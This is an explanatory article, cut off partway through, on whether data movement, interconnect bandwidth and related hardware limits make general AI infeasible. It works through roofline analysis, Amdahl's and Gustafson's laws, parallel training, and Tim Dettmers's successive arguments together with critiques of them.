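# Do hardware limits such as interconnect bandwidth make general AI infeasible?

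## How the movement of data limits a computer's speed

General AI (or AGI, for artificial general intelligence) is a machine able to do the full range of intellectual tasks a human can. Whether anyone can build one depends partly on hardware. AI developers have made much of their progress by using more computation for each model, with faster chips and with thousands of chips at once. The movement of data limits both methods, because a processor can only work on data that has reached it. Computers slow down when data arrives too late, and each added processor helps less as the processors spend more of their time exchanging results. Some researchers, chiefly the computer scientist Tim Dettmers, conclude that these limits put general AI out of reach. Others calculate that the limits only cap the size of the computation behind a single model, or that much of the capacity of present hardware is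 still unused.

### Arithmetic and the delivery of data

A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, is a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Running it consists mostly of multiplying matrices (grids) of parameters by matrices of incoming data. Google's AI chip, the TPU, is a core that specializes in matrix multiplication, attached to a stack of fast memory, according to *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind. GPUs from NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, have the same basic design.

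Engineers rate the core in FLOP/s, the number of FLOPs it does per second. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. NVIDIA's H100 has a peak rate of 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit (two-byte) numbers, so a trillion operations take it about a millisecond. In practice, the H100 and its successor, the B200, usually reach 80 to 85 percent of their peak rates, according to *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the textbook *How To Scale Your Model*.

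Bandwidth is the amount of data a connection carries per second. Latency is the delay before data starts to arrive, however small the message. The time to send a message is roughly the latency plus the message's size divided by the bandwidth. On a link with a latency of 5 microseconds and a bandwidth of 50 gigabytes per second, a gigabyte takes about 20 milliseconds, so the latency hardly matters. A kilobyte takes 5.02 microseconds, almost all of it latency, so doubling the bandwidth would save only a hundredth of a microsecond.

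Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read its own memory. The interconnect, the links and switches that join chips within a rack or across a data centre, is much slower than memory. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, a data sheet from a semiconductor research firm, gives the rates below for machines with NVIDIA chips in groups of eight. The last two columns each show the arithmetic rate divided by a bandwidth.

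| Chip | Arithmetic on 16-bit numbers (trillion FLOP/s) | Own memory (TB/s) | Links within the group (TB/s) | Network beyond the group (TB/s) | FLOP per byte from memory | FLOP per byte from the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 295 | 19,800 |
| H200 | 989 | 4.8 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 206 | 19,800 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 8 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 281 | 45,000 |

Between the H100 and the B200, memory bandwidth kept pace with arithmetic speed, while the network in these machines did not change. A B200 has one-eighteenth as much bandwidth to chips outside the group that shares its fast links as it has to chips within it. NVIDIA has responded by enlarging the group. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* describes a rack in which 72 chips share the fast links.

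Such comparisons depend on the format of the numbers. NVIDIA rates its newer Rubin chip at 35,000 trillion FLOP/s for training with 4-bit numbers, and Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives its memory bandwidth as 22 TB/s. That makes about 1,600 operations per byte, more than five times the H100's 295. Most of the increase comes from the switch from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers, because a byte holds two 4-bit numbers but only half of a 16-bit one. Per number read, the ratio rose only from about 590 to about 800.

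An H100 working with 16-bit numbers therefore has to do some 295 operations on every byte it reads, or its core will idle for part of the time. Whether it can depends on the job. The *arithmetic intensity* of a computation is the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves:

$$\text{arithmetic intensity} = \frac{\text{FLOP performed}}{\text{bytes moved}}$$

Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, turned this into a rule that engineers still use:

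$$\text{attainable FLOP/s} = \min(\text{peak FLOP/s},\ \text{bandwidth} \times \text{intensity})$$

They preferred the term operational intensity and counted only traffic to and from main memory, but the same reasoning applies to any connection. The rule assumes that a chip can fetch the next data while it works on the current data. If arithmetic and data movement overlap perfectly, a job takes as long as the slower of the two. With no overlap, it takes the sum of both times, which is at most twice as long.

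NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* gives the example of a network layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs. The layer has about 4.2 million parameters, which take up 8.4 megabytes at two bytes each. To process a single set of inputs, the chip reads each parameter once and uses it in two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the intensity is 1 FLOP per byte. On an H100, the reading takes 2.5 microseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.0085 microseconds, so the core is idle more than 99 percent of the time.

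If the chip processes 512 inputs in a batch, it still reads the parameters only once but uses each of them 512 times. The inputs and outputs add about 5 megabytes of traffic, and the intensity rises to 315, just above what the H100 needs. Reading and writing take 4.1 microseconds and the arithmetic takes 4.3, so the chip does 512 times as much work as it does for a single input in 1.7 times the time.

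Batching of this kind is the main reason AI chips are usable, but it isn't always possible. A dot product (multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry, then add up the results) does about half an operation per byte, however long the lists are. Many of the small operations between a network's layers have a similarly low intensity. A model that writes text for one user, one word at a time, is close to the single-input case.

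A faster core does not speed up a program that is limited by memory bandwidth. Williams and colleagues illustrated this with two AMD processors, the Opteron X2 and its successor, the X4. The X4 had slightly more than four times the peak arithmetic rate, but AMD kept the same socket and therefore the same peak memory bandwidth. To reach full speed, a program now had to perform 4.4 operations for each byte it moved to or from memory, up from 1.0 on the X2. Programs that performed one operation per byte or fewer gained nothing from the higher arithmetic rate.

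Latency can leave a chip idle even when the intensity is high. NVIDIA gives the example of a program that reads 16 bytes and then does 16,000 operations on them in a single thread (one sequence of instructions). At 1,000 operations per byte, arithmetic should limit the program's speed, but nearly all of the chip is idle because a GPU hides delays by switching among many threads, and this program has only one.

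Engineers measure the combined effect of all such losses by *utilization*, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that goes into useful model computation. Most of the numbers in the dispute over hardware limits are claims about how high utilization can stay as machines grow.

### What more processors can do

The oldest argument against large parallel machines comes from Amdahl (1967), a computer designer then at IBM. He observed that about 40 percent of the instructions in production runs went to managing data, or "housekeeping", and that this share had barely changed in ten years. He thought a machine built for one purpose might halve the share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. Housekeeping seemed to be sequential, with each step depending on the one before, so extra processors could not share it. This limited throughput to five to seven times that of a single processor.

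Amdahl's paper contains no equations. The formula that now goes by the name of Amdahl's law is a later rendering of the argument. Let $p$ be the share of a job, by time on one processor, that several processors can divide among themselves, and let $n$ be the number of processors. The speedup is

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/n}$$

If the parallel share of a job, $p$, is 99 percent, a hundred processors make the job about 50 times faster, a thousand about 91 times, and ten thousand about 99 times. As the number of processors $n$ grows, $p/n$ shrinks towards zero and the speedup $S$ approaches $1/(1-p)$, which is 100 here. The speedup can't exceed 100 because the other 1 percent of the job still takes as long as it did on one processor.

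Amdahl's formula can overestimate the performance of parallel machines because it leaves out the time spent on communication. Amdahl did account for such delays in a separate estimate. He estimated that two processors sharing a memory need about 2.2 times the hardware of one but deliver about 1.8 times the performance, because they sometimes need the same part of the memory at the same moment.

Two decades later Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, attacked a different assumption, that the job stays the same size. Outside academic research, he wrote, hardly anyone runs a fixed problem on more and more processors. People with a larger machine simulate a finer grid or more time steps, and fill the time they have. In his experience at Sandia National Laboratories the parallel part of a program grew with the problem, while the loading of the program and the other serial parts did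 not. If $s'$ is the serial share of the time as measured on the parallel machine, then

$$\text{scaled speedup} = s' + (1-s')\,n$$

For 1,024 processors and a serial share of 1 percent, this gives a speedup of 1,014. Amdahl's law, with $1-p$ set to 1 percent, gives 91. On 1,024 processors, Gustafson's group had measured speedups of 1,016 for a simulation of unstable fluid flow, 1,020 for surface waves and 1,021 for stress in a beam.

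The Sandia group's result is consistent with Amdahl's law, although *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988) recorded that May that newspaper stories had suggested the group had disproved a basic law of computing. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* points out that the new formula defines the serial share relative to the running time on the parallel machine, while Amdahl's law uses the running time on one processor. A job that is 1 percent serial on 1,024 processors would be about 0.001 percent serial on one, because a single processor would have to do all of the parallel work. With that smaller share, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 1,014, the same as the new formula.

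The two laws use the same arithmetic but assume different uses for a bigger machine. AI developers, like Gustafson's colleagues, have mostly wanted to do a larger job in the same time. When Google tested its TPU v4 chips, it enlarged the language model in proportion to the number of chips and reported that utilization held up very well. This was the manufacturer's own test, on hardware it has since replaced. Amdahl's law still applies to anyone who wants to train the same model sooner or get a faster answer from an existing one. And however large the job, no one has found a way to run the steps of training at the same time, because each step starts from the result of the one before.

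### One step of training

A training run is the whole computation that produces one model. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, describes it as three repeated steps: a forward pass, a backward pass and an update. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of data and produces outputs. The backward pass calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the error in those outputs, and the resulting list of numbers is the gradient. The update then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

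The simplest way to spread a training step over many chips is data parallelism. Each chip holds a full copy of the model and runs the forward and backward passes on its own share of the batch to compute a gradient. The chips then exchange and average their gradients, an operation called an AllReduce. Every chip applies the same averaged update, so the copies stay identical.

How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* derives the point at which the exchange becomes the bottleneck. Let the batch contain $B$ tokens (words or pieces of words), divided among $X$ chips, each with an arithmetic rate $C$ and an interconnect bandwidth $W$. Consider a layer that consists of two matrices with $DF$ parameters each. Its backward pass takes four matrix multiplications at two operations per parameter per token, hence $8DF \cdot B/X$ operations on each chip. The exchange moves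 two matrices at two bytes per parameter, and an AllReduce costs twice the size of what it averages, hence $8DF$ bytes. The arithmetic takes longer than the exchange when

$$\frac{8DF \cdot B}{X \cdot C} > \frac{8DF}{W}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \frac{B}{X} > \frac{C}{W}$$

The size of the model cancels out, leaving the familiar comparison of arithmetic with bandwidth, here the bandwidth of the links between chips. Each chip needs enough tokens per step to keep it busy while the gradients travel. For Google's TPU v5p, the threshold is about 2,550 tokens per chip with the links in one direction in use, and about 850 with all three directions in use. At the lower threshold, a full set of 8,960 chips needs a batch of 7.6 million tokens. DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, trained on about 40 million tokens per step, according to its developers, which would be enough for about 47,000 chips. Based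 on these numbers, How To Scale Your Model describes it as "fairly hard" for data parallelism to run into the bandwidth limit.

If the batch stays fixed and the number of chips doubles, each chip has half as much arithmetic to do, but exchanging data between chips takes as long as before. Developers can compensate by enlarging the batch, but beyond the *critical batch size*, more data per step hardly reduces the number of steps needed. Latency also sets a minimum time for each step, because no exchange can finish before a message has crossed the machine, however little arithmetic each chip has to do.

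Memory is also a constraint. With a common training method, each parameter takes up 10 bytes of a chip's memory, so a TPU v5p with 96 gigabytes can hold at most about 9 billion parameters, with no room for anything else. For larger models, engineers have to split the model as well as the data across chips, and each of the several ways to do this adds its own data traffic. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood) performance optimizations*, a guide to a more recent TPU, warns that simply maximizing the degree of parallelism will often leave a job waiting on communication, and recommends the simplest division that fits in memory.

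Lower utilization makes a training run longer. Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. How To Scale Your Model estimates that 18,823 TPU v5p chips at 50 percent utilization could do this in about 17 days. At 25 percent, the same run would take 34 days, and the developer would pay for twice as much chip time to get the same model.

### Three meanings of "infeasible"

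The claim that hardware limits make general AI infeasible can mean that they make it *impossible*, make it *impractical*, or *delay* it. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support another.

General AI would be impossible on classical (non-quantum) computers only if none could ever do what a human mind does, however large it was and however long it ran. Bandwidth and latency don't affect this, because a slow machine with enough memory and time can carry out the same operations as a fast one and reach the same result. Someone arguing for impossibility would have to show that human thought involves something no classical computer can reproduce, which is a claim about minds and physics.

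Arguments from data movement are best suited to showing that general AI is impractical. A machine could do the job in principle, but training it might take five centuries, each answer might take a month, or the electricity might cost more than the human labour it replaced. These objections are serious, but they depend on the budget and the deadline, so a government willing to spend a hundred times as much as a company faces a different limit.

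Delay means that general AI has to wait years or decades for better hardware. If hardware falls short by a factor $G$, and its useful capacity doubles every $T$ years, the wait is $T \log_2 G$ years. A shortfall of a factor of 1,000 means a wait of about 20 years if capacity doubles every two years, and about 100 if it doubles every ten. If improvement stops before the gap is closed, general AI remains impractical. Much of the disagreement over hardware is about how long each doubling will take.

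Any claim that hardware limits make general AI impractical or delay it has to compare the most that hardware can reach with the least that general AI requires, in the same unit. Suppose someone proves that no training run can ever exceed 10³⁰ FLOP. That limit would rule out producing general AI in a single training run if doing so requires 10³³ FLOP, but it wouldn't be an obstacle if 10²⁷ FLOP is enough.

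What hardware can reach is easier to estimate than what general AI requires. Specifications, measurements and some physics give a fair idea of the hardware's limits. No one has built a machine that everyone accepts as general AI, so researchers have to estimate the requirement indirectly, using methods such as comparison with the brain or extrapolation from existing models. The requirement also depends on the definition of general AI. Dettmers (2025) includes physical tasks as well as intellectual ones, which may raise the requirement. Both estimates need a date, because better chips raise what hardware can reach and better algorithms lower what general AI requires.

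## The case that hardware limits rule out general AI

Tim Dettmers has argued since 2015 that hardware limits, especially on moving data, are an obstacle to general AI. He first expected them to cause a long delay, but over ten years he came to believe that general AI will never happen. He is a professor who knows the hardware well, and his reputation comes from methods that store a model's parameters in fewer bits so that a chip has less data to move. One of these methods, QLoRA, became widely used in the industry, according to his *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026).

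### 2015: a gap of 21 doublings

Dettmers first made the case in a blog post responding to the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil had estimated the brain's computing power and extrapolated the growth of computers, and he expected computers to match that power around 2020 and human-level AI to follow around 2030. Dettmers used the same method with different estimates of the brain's computing power and the growth of computers.

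He estimated the brain's computing power at 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, on the view that a single neuron works like a small neural network. He considered this a lower bound because it leaves out learning, gene regulation and much else that happens inside neurons. He compared it with Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer that then led the TOP500 ranking, which he credited with only 0.58 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

That figure is low because of the benchmark Dettmers chose. The TOP500 ranking uses LINPACK, which operates on dense matrices. These operations have a high arithmetic intensity, so LINPACK mostly tests the speed of arithmetic. Dettmers instead used HPCG (high performance conjugate gradient), which operates on matrices that are almost entirely zeros. It uses most numbers only once or twice each time it reads them from memory, and all the machines must regularly combine their results before any of them can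 continue. HPCG therefore tests memory and interconnect, which Dettmers thought had become more important than arithmetic.

Tianhe-2 scored about 34 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on LINPACK, nearly 60 times its HPCG result. Using HPCG instead of LINPACK therefore adds about six doublings to the gap. Neural networks consist mostly of dense matrix multiplications, so LINPACK would seem the better benchmark for them. Dettmers thought that even HPCG overstated the hardware's performance, because computers training a neural network together must exchange gradients at every step. He pointed out that when the connections between computers are slow, each added computer makes training slower. But if each chip has enough data per step to stay busy during the exchange, training behaves more like LINPACK.

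The gap between the two numbers, in doublings, is

$$\log_2\frac{1.075\times10^{21}}{0.58\times10^{15}} \approx 20.8$$

which Dettmers rounded to 21. How long 21 doublings take depends on the pace of improvement, and he had several reasons to expect a slow one. Interconnect bandwidth, by his estimate, doubled only about every three years. The bandwidth of ordinary memory was almost static, and he saw nothing that could raise it further after stacked memory chips. He expected quantum tunnelling, in which electrons leak into neighbouring circuits, to trouble chipmakers from 2016 or 2017, and transistors to shrink to a handful of atoms from around 2025. Tianhe-2 already used 24 megawatts, or about $23 million worth of electricity a year. He gave four dates:

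| Basis of the estimate | Time per doubling | Machine matches the brain in |
|---|---|---|
| "Moore's Law" | about 1 year | 2037 |
| Growth over the previous 60 years | 1.8 years | 2053 |
| Interconnect bandwidth as the bottleneck | 3 years | 2078 |
| The same, with a larger gap | 3 years | perhaps after 2100 |

The date of 2037 is oddly early. Dettmers attributed it to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but 21 doublings by 2037 would require one about every year. At two years per doubling, the date would be 2057. His date beyond 2100 rests on his view that the brain does more than 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s and that AI programs run more slowly than the HPCG benchmark. At three years per doubling, moving the date from 2078 to 2100 takes about seven more doublings, so he would have to have underestimated the computing power needed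 by a factor of about 160.

Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The brain performs at least 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.
2. General AI needs at least as much computation as the brain.
3. The best supercomputer manages 0.58 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in practical work.
4. Practical speed doubles about every three years, because bandwidth sets the pace.
5. Therefore no machine will have enough computing power for general AI until about 2078, and probably not until later.

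This version makes the necessary comparison between what hardware can reach and what general AI requires. Dettmers gave both numbers in the same unit, and the conclusion follows from the premises. It implies a delay of 63 years, because closing the gap takes 21 doublings at three years each. A rich government could not have avoided this delay by buying more hardware in 2015. It would have needed 1.85 million copies of Tianhe-2, even if the copies never had to exchange any data. At $23 million a year each, their electricity would have cost about $43 trillion a year.

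The argument depends most on the premise that general AI needs as much computation as the brain. Dettmers reasoned that because brains use a lot of energy, natural selection should have made them about as efficient as they can be. He also dismissed the hope for better algorithms as unfalsifiable, since only success could settle the matter. Neither reason is decisive. Natural selection acted on cells that run on food, not on designs suited to silicon, and a claim that nobody can disprove in advance may still be true. If someone does find a more efficient algorithm, general AI will arrive sooner, regardless of how much computation the brain uses.

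In his replies to readers, Dettmers went further than in the post. He wrote that general AI would take at least a century at the current rate of progress, and that he expected it to take much longer.

### 2020: from delay to impossibility

In August 2020, users of LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI, posted forecasts for human-level AI in *Forecasting thread AI timelines* (2020). The median of the combined forecasts was 2047. Dettmers, who posts there as tim_dettmers, wrote that general AI would be "physically impossible with classical computers". He added that his opinion had not changed since 2015, although he had given dates then.

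Dettmers had also changed his reasons, now describing an end to hardware improvement rather than a slow rate of it. Structures can't be smaller than atoms, a given area can only shed so much heat, smaller printed structures have more defects, on-chip memory does not speed up in proportion to its size, and nothing travels faster than light. He expected chipmakers to reach all of these limits within a couple of years. He thought a further 100-fold improvement was realistic and called anything beyond that wishful thinking.

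The obvious answer is to use more chips. Dettmers replied that "networking scales abysmally" and that there is a maximum cluster size beyond which a bigger machine does less. Doubling the number of GPUs, he wrote, sometimes doubles the training time. Amdahl's law can't explain this, because it only predicts that extra processors will help less and less. To get an actual slowdown, the cost of communication has to grow with the number of processors. In a simple model, a job takes $a$ seconds on one processor and each processor adds $b$ seconds of communication, so the total time on $n$ processors is

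$$T(n) = \frac{a}{n} + bn$$

The time is shortest at $n = \sqrt{a/b}$. If the job takes 1,000 seconds on one processor and each processor adds a millisecond, it finishes fastest with 1,000 processors, in 2 seconds. With 2,000 processors it takes 2.5 seconds, with 10,000 about 10 seconds, and with 20,000 about 20 seconds. At that point doubling the number of processors doubles the time, as Dettmers observed.

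The best cluster size in this model depends on the job. If the job is 100 times larger, the best number of processors rises from 1,000 to 10,000. Engineers can also arrange many exchanges between processors so that the time they take grows far more slowly than the number of processors. The maximum cluster size therefore varies with the job and the network design, and Dettmers did not calculate it for any particular case.

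The steps of the 2020 argument are:

1. Intelligence depends on the amount of computation.
2. Physical limits allow classical hardware about 100 times more capability than in 2020, and better-suited networks, such as mixtures of experts (models that use only some of their parameters for each input), allow another 10 to 100 times.
3. A maximum cluster size prevents developers from making up the rest with more machines.
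4. Human-level intelligence needs far more than that.
5. Therefore no classical computer will ever reach it.

Dettmers put the remaining hardware improvement at four orders of magnitude but gave no figure for the computing speed required. He did refer back to his 2015 post, so suppose he still had its brain estimate of about 10²¹ FLOP/s in mind. Even with the full improvement, a machine would have to start from a practical speed of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to reach that, about 170 times what Tianhe-2 delivered. The argument is at least coherent if the brain estimate is right. But if that estimate is ten thousand times too high, the requirement falls to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and the same hardware limits don't rule out general AI.

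Another commenter asked about the brain, a physical object that has general intelligence and, as far as anyone knows, is not a quantum computer. Dettmers agreed that it isn't one, but said its advantage is density. It packs in far more computation than any silicon design could at about 20 watts, and silicon chips stacked that densely would overheat. He also doubted that anyone would ever understand the brain's proteins well enough to build one from biological parts. His argument is about what people can manufacture. Brains show that physics permits human intelligence in a small space at low power, so "physically impossible" can only apply to particular technologies.

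Dettmers thought only quantum computing might overcome these limits. If error correction had low enough overhead, he thought, quantum computers might overtake classical ones in 2035 and be vastly more powerful by 2037, though developers might still be unable to supply them with data fast enough. He put the probability of general AI at zero if quantum computers failed.

Dettmers's conclusion depended as much on his definition of general AI as on his view of the hardware. He required a system that never makes the "silly" mistakes a competent person would avoid. If it only had to solve problems better than humans on average, he wrote, he would largely agree with the forecast of Ethan Perez, another AI researcher in the thread. Perez gave a 25 percent chance that developers would build general AI between 2024 and 2037 by scaling up and combining existing techniques. He spread most of the remaining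 probability evenly over the century, with 15 percent for the time after 2100. He assigned only 5 percentage points to the possibility that people would have the right ideas by 2100 but lack the computing power. He also expected communication bandwidth to become a serious problem for models more than 1,000 times the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, and said he mostly deferred to Dettmers on such limits. With the same hardware, Dettmers could therefore accept roughly an 85 percent chance of general AI by 2100 or consider it impossible, depending on whether his definition allowed silly mistakes.

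*Forecasting thread AI timelines* raises a separate objection to the speed-of-light argument. A neuron takes about 5 milliseconds to pass on a signal. Light travels about 1,500 kilometres in that time, which is close to the radius of the moon, so a computer the size of the moon could pass signals between its parts as quickly as a brain does. The speed of light alone therefore doesn't rule out a machine that thinks at human speed. This comparison leaves out the cost of the links. It also doesn't help much with training, where each step must be much faster than a neuron because developers want a model to get through far more text in a few months than a person could read in a lifetime.

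### 2025: the rising price of progress

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers (2025) based his argument on the resources that progress requires. His earlier argument had relied on an estimate of the brain's computing power.

Dettmers wrote that computation is physical and consists of bringing distant information together in one place and combining it there. Smaller transistors have made combining information take very few resources, so moving it now takes relatively more. He claimed that the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. His example was the caches on a chip, the small memories that hold data close to the core. The larger caches use the same technology as the smallest but are slower because they are further away.

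Chipmakers could easily put 10 exaflops (10¹⁹ FLOP/s) on a single chip, he wrote, but they couldn't supply it with data. To run at full speed with the 8 TB/s memory bandwidth of NVIDIA's B200, such a chip would have to perform 1.25 million operations on every byte it reads. The B200 itself has to perform 281.

Dettmers argued that GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018 and that manufacturers have since relied on one-time gains, such as special circuits for matrix multiplication, faster stacked memory, and a move from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then 4-bit ones. Halving the bits in each number lets a chip move twice as many numbers per second, but two more halvings after 4 bits would leave a single bit. He expected improvements in how engineers connect chips within a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027. He also considered the transformer, the network design behind current language models,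 close to the physical optimum.

The argument's central claim is that, as a general rule, linear progress needs exponential resources. Dettmers gave two reasons. First, resources take up space and get in each other's way, so pooling more of them gets increasingly hard. Second, ideas within a field are related, so each new one mostly refines earlier ones. His example is particle physics, where individuals once made major discoveries but experiments costing billions now mostly rule out theories.

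He offered no measurements for this rule, but an earlier study had put numbers on something similar. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, collected 1,058 papers and compared the accuracy of AI systems with the computation they used. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, they found that computation grew with about the ninth power of performance. If $E$ is the error rate and $C$ the computation, then

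$$E \propto C^{-1/9}$$

Halving the error takes 2⁹ = 512 times as much computation, and halving it twice takes about 262,000 times as much. If each halving counts as one step of progress, linear progress does need exponential resources. The estimate is rough. The 95 percent confidence interval for the exponent runs from 7 to 13.9, so a halving could take anywhere from 128 to about 15,000 times as much computation.

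Thompson and colleagues also projected the cost of further progress on the hardware of the time. Cutting the ImageNet error from 11.5 to 5 percent would take about 100,000 times more computation and cost some $100 billion, and reaching 1 percent would cost $10²⁰. These figures assume a power law. An exponential curve fitted the data about equally well but put the cost of reaching 5 percent at $10¹⁹. Because the two estimates differ by a factor of 100 million even this close to the starting point, neither curve is a reliable guide to the cost of any given level of ability.

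They expected the cost to force developers towards more efficient methods rather than stop progress. They saw room for such methods because, in statistical theory, the computation needed grows with at least about the fourth power of performance. At that minimum, halving the error would take only 16 times as much computation. In one version of their analysis, three years of better algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in computing power, or a doubling about every eleven months. They were unsure whether this held for the most advanced systems, or whether finding better algorithms itself takes more computing power.

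Dettmers drew a harsher conclusion because he thought GPUs had stopped improving. Linear gains from scaling always needed exponentially more computation, he argued, but GPUs also improved exponentially, so costs rose only roughly linearly. Without those improvements, he expected costs to grow exponentially, and in December 2025 he predicted that scaling would last one more year, or maybe two.

The history that Thompson and colleagues describe only partly fits this account. From 2012 to 2019, the computation used by leading systems grew about tenfold a year, far faster than chips improved, mostly because developers used more machines for longer. In 2012, researchers trained AlexNet, the network that started the boom in image recognition, on 2 GPUs in five to six days. In 2019, NoisyStudent took about 1,000 of Google's TPUs for six days. Developers paid exponentially more during these years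 of rapid progress, which means that scaling can continue for a while without better chips, although budgets can't grow tenfold a year for long.

In steps, the argument of 2025 is:

1. Equal steps of progress need exponentially growing resources.
2. Better GPUs used to supply this growth and no longer do.
3. Further scaling will therefore become physically infeasible within one or two years.
4. Neither new network designs nor machines that improve themselves can escape these diminishing returns.
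5. General AI has to do physical work too, and the data to train robots for it is too expensive to collect.
6. Therefore general AI will never happen.

Dettmers did not estimate what general AI needs. If scaling has one or two years left, general AI is out of reach only if it needs more than that scaling and better methods can provide. Someone who believed that existing models were close to general AI could accept everything he wrote about GPUs and still expect it by 2027.

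He argued that better methods could not get around the hardware limits because the transformer can hardly improve. Yet in the same essay he praised Moonshot AI and Z.ai, two small Chinese developers, for matching the leading laboratories with few resources, and wrote that they might build the best model if they "innovate beyond scale". His own team at the Allen Institute for AI started working on programming agents with 32 GPUs, and found a cheap way to train a mid-sized model until it matched or beat the larger model that had generated its training data, at least on a particular company's code. If methods can substitute for hardware to this extent, hardware limits do not determine how capable AI can become.

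Dettmers's requirement that general AI do physical work makes his conclusion easier to defend but less about hardware. He objected that people who predict general AI usually leave out physical tasks, the largest part of the economy. He doubts that machines will take over these tasks because collecting real-world data is expensive and many of the remaining jobs have little value. For example, he would rather spend a few minutes folding his own laundry than leave it to a mediocre robot. Faster links between chips would not change any of this. A machine that could do every intellectual task but not fold a shirt would be general AI by the usual definition, and the argument about robots has no bearing on whether anyone can build it.

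One reader of *Why AGI Will Not Happen* objected that Dettmers considered only GPUs and left out analog hardware such as memristors. Memristors can do arithmetic where they store data, which in principle reduces the need to move it. Thompson and colleagues had already listed analog and optical machines as possible ways around hardware limits, but added that none had displaced GPUs and similar chips.

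### What remains without "never"

A weaker conclusion still holds despite these objections: computation can't keep growing as fast as it did in the 2010s. Suppose developers want ten times more computation every year and useful hardware performance per dollar doubles every three years, as Dettmers assumed for interconnects in 2015. Spending then has to grow about eightfold a year. A developer who starts with a $100 million training run would have to spend more than the whole world produces in a year by the seventh year. Faster improvement in chips would postpone that point by a few years at most. It is unclear when growth will slow and what AI systems will be able to do by then.

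Dettmers's argument against runaway self-improvement, in which some people expect an AI system as capable as its designers to redesign itself faster and faster, is also partly right. He replied that such a system would still have to wait for new memory chips to be developed, manufactured and tested. Factories and tests do take time, however clever the designer is, but his claim that the system couldn't speed up this work at all goes too far.

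Someone can hold this view and still find AI useful. In January 2026, a month after publishing *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers advised his readers to let AI agents write more than 90 percent of their code and text. He expects AI to improve steadily and spread through the economy as computers and the internet did, without a sudden arrival of general AI.

### Physical limits and failed forecasts

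Critics of Dettmers often point to the history of Moore's law. Engineers and journalists have predicted its end many times, and each time chipmakers found new materials, transistor shapes or ways to stack components. These critics therefore give little weight to a warning that chips will stop improving within a couple of years.

Dettmers can reply that past progress doesn't remove physical limits. Engineers can't build a transistor smaller than an atom or send a signal faster than light, however many earlier predictions of a limit have failed. An exponential trend in a finite world has to end at some point, and nearly all predictions of its end were bound to come too early, so their failure doesn't show that the trend will continue.

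This reply protects only part of his case. The size of atoms and the speed of light are fixed, but heat removal, printing defects and memory bandwidth depend on the technology, and engineers have a record of finding ways around limits in all three. His dates are also forecasts, even where the limits behind them are physical laws. Transistors certainly can't shrink forever, but his claim that they would stop "within a couple of years" of 2020 was a prediction, and whether it came true should count in judging his case.

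A limit on transistor size also doesn't determine how many chips can be made or what they cost. Factories can keep making a mature design more cheaply as they gain experience, and developers can then buy more chips. The maximum cluster size is therefore important to Dettmers's argument, because without it developers could make up for slower chips by using more of them. Showing that the speed of light and link bandwidth put a ceiling on AI requires calculating how many chips can work on one model before adding another stops helping.

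## The case that data movement caps the size of training runs

*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates how many chips can share a training run before adding more stops helping, a calculation missing from Dettmers's argument. Ege Erdil was a researcher at Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the growth of AI. A direct test would have taken millions of chips, so he and David Schneider-Joseph wrote a simulator. Assuming H100 chips and a three-month run, they found that chips start to lose a lot of time waiting for data at about 10²⁸ FLOP, and that above about 10³¹ FLOP no number of chips can finish the run in time. Epoch AI's shorter account of the same work, *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, puts the two thresholds at 2 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. The largest run known at the time had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

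### Four ways to divide the work

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph count only the matrix multiplications, which developers can divide among chips in four ways.

In data parallelism, the copies of the model exchange gradients once per step. Each copy, which may take up several chips, has to receive about two numbers for every parameter, so the total traffic grows in proportion to the number of copies.

Tensor parallelism gives each chip a block of every matrix, and each chip computes part of each result. The chips have to add up these parts before they can continue, so they communicate after every one or two multiplications in every layer. Developers mostly do this only within a server, where the links are fastest. At large scale, engineers can limit the growth in traffic by cutting each matrix along both sides. Total traffic then only doubles when the number of chips quadruples.

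Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a few of the model's layers, as on an assembly line. The traffic is light because a chip only passes its output to the next stage, but chips sit idle while they wait for work to arrive. To shorten the wait, engineers cut the batch into $m$ microbatches and feed them in one after another. With $P$ stages, the idle share of the time is

$$\frac{P-1}{P-1+m}$$

With eight pipeline stages, the chips are idle seven-eighths of the time if the batch is undivided and 18 percent of the time if it is split into 32 microbatches. A newer schedule removes the idle time if there are at least $2P-1$ microbatches, where $P$ is the number of stages. But smaller microbatches involve less computation per byte of data moved.

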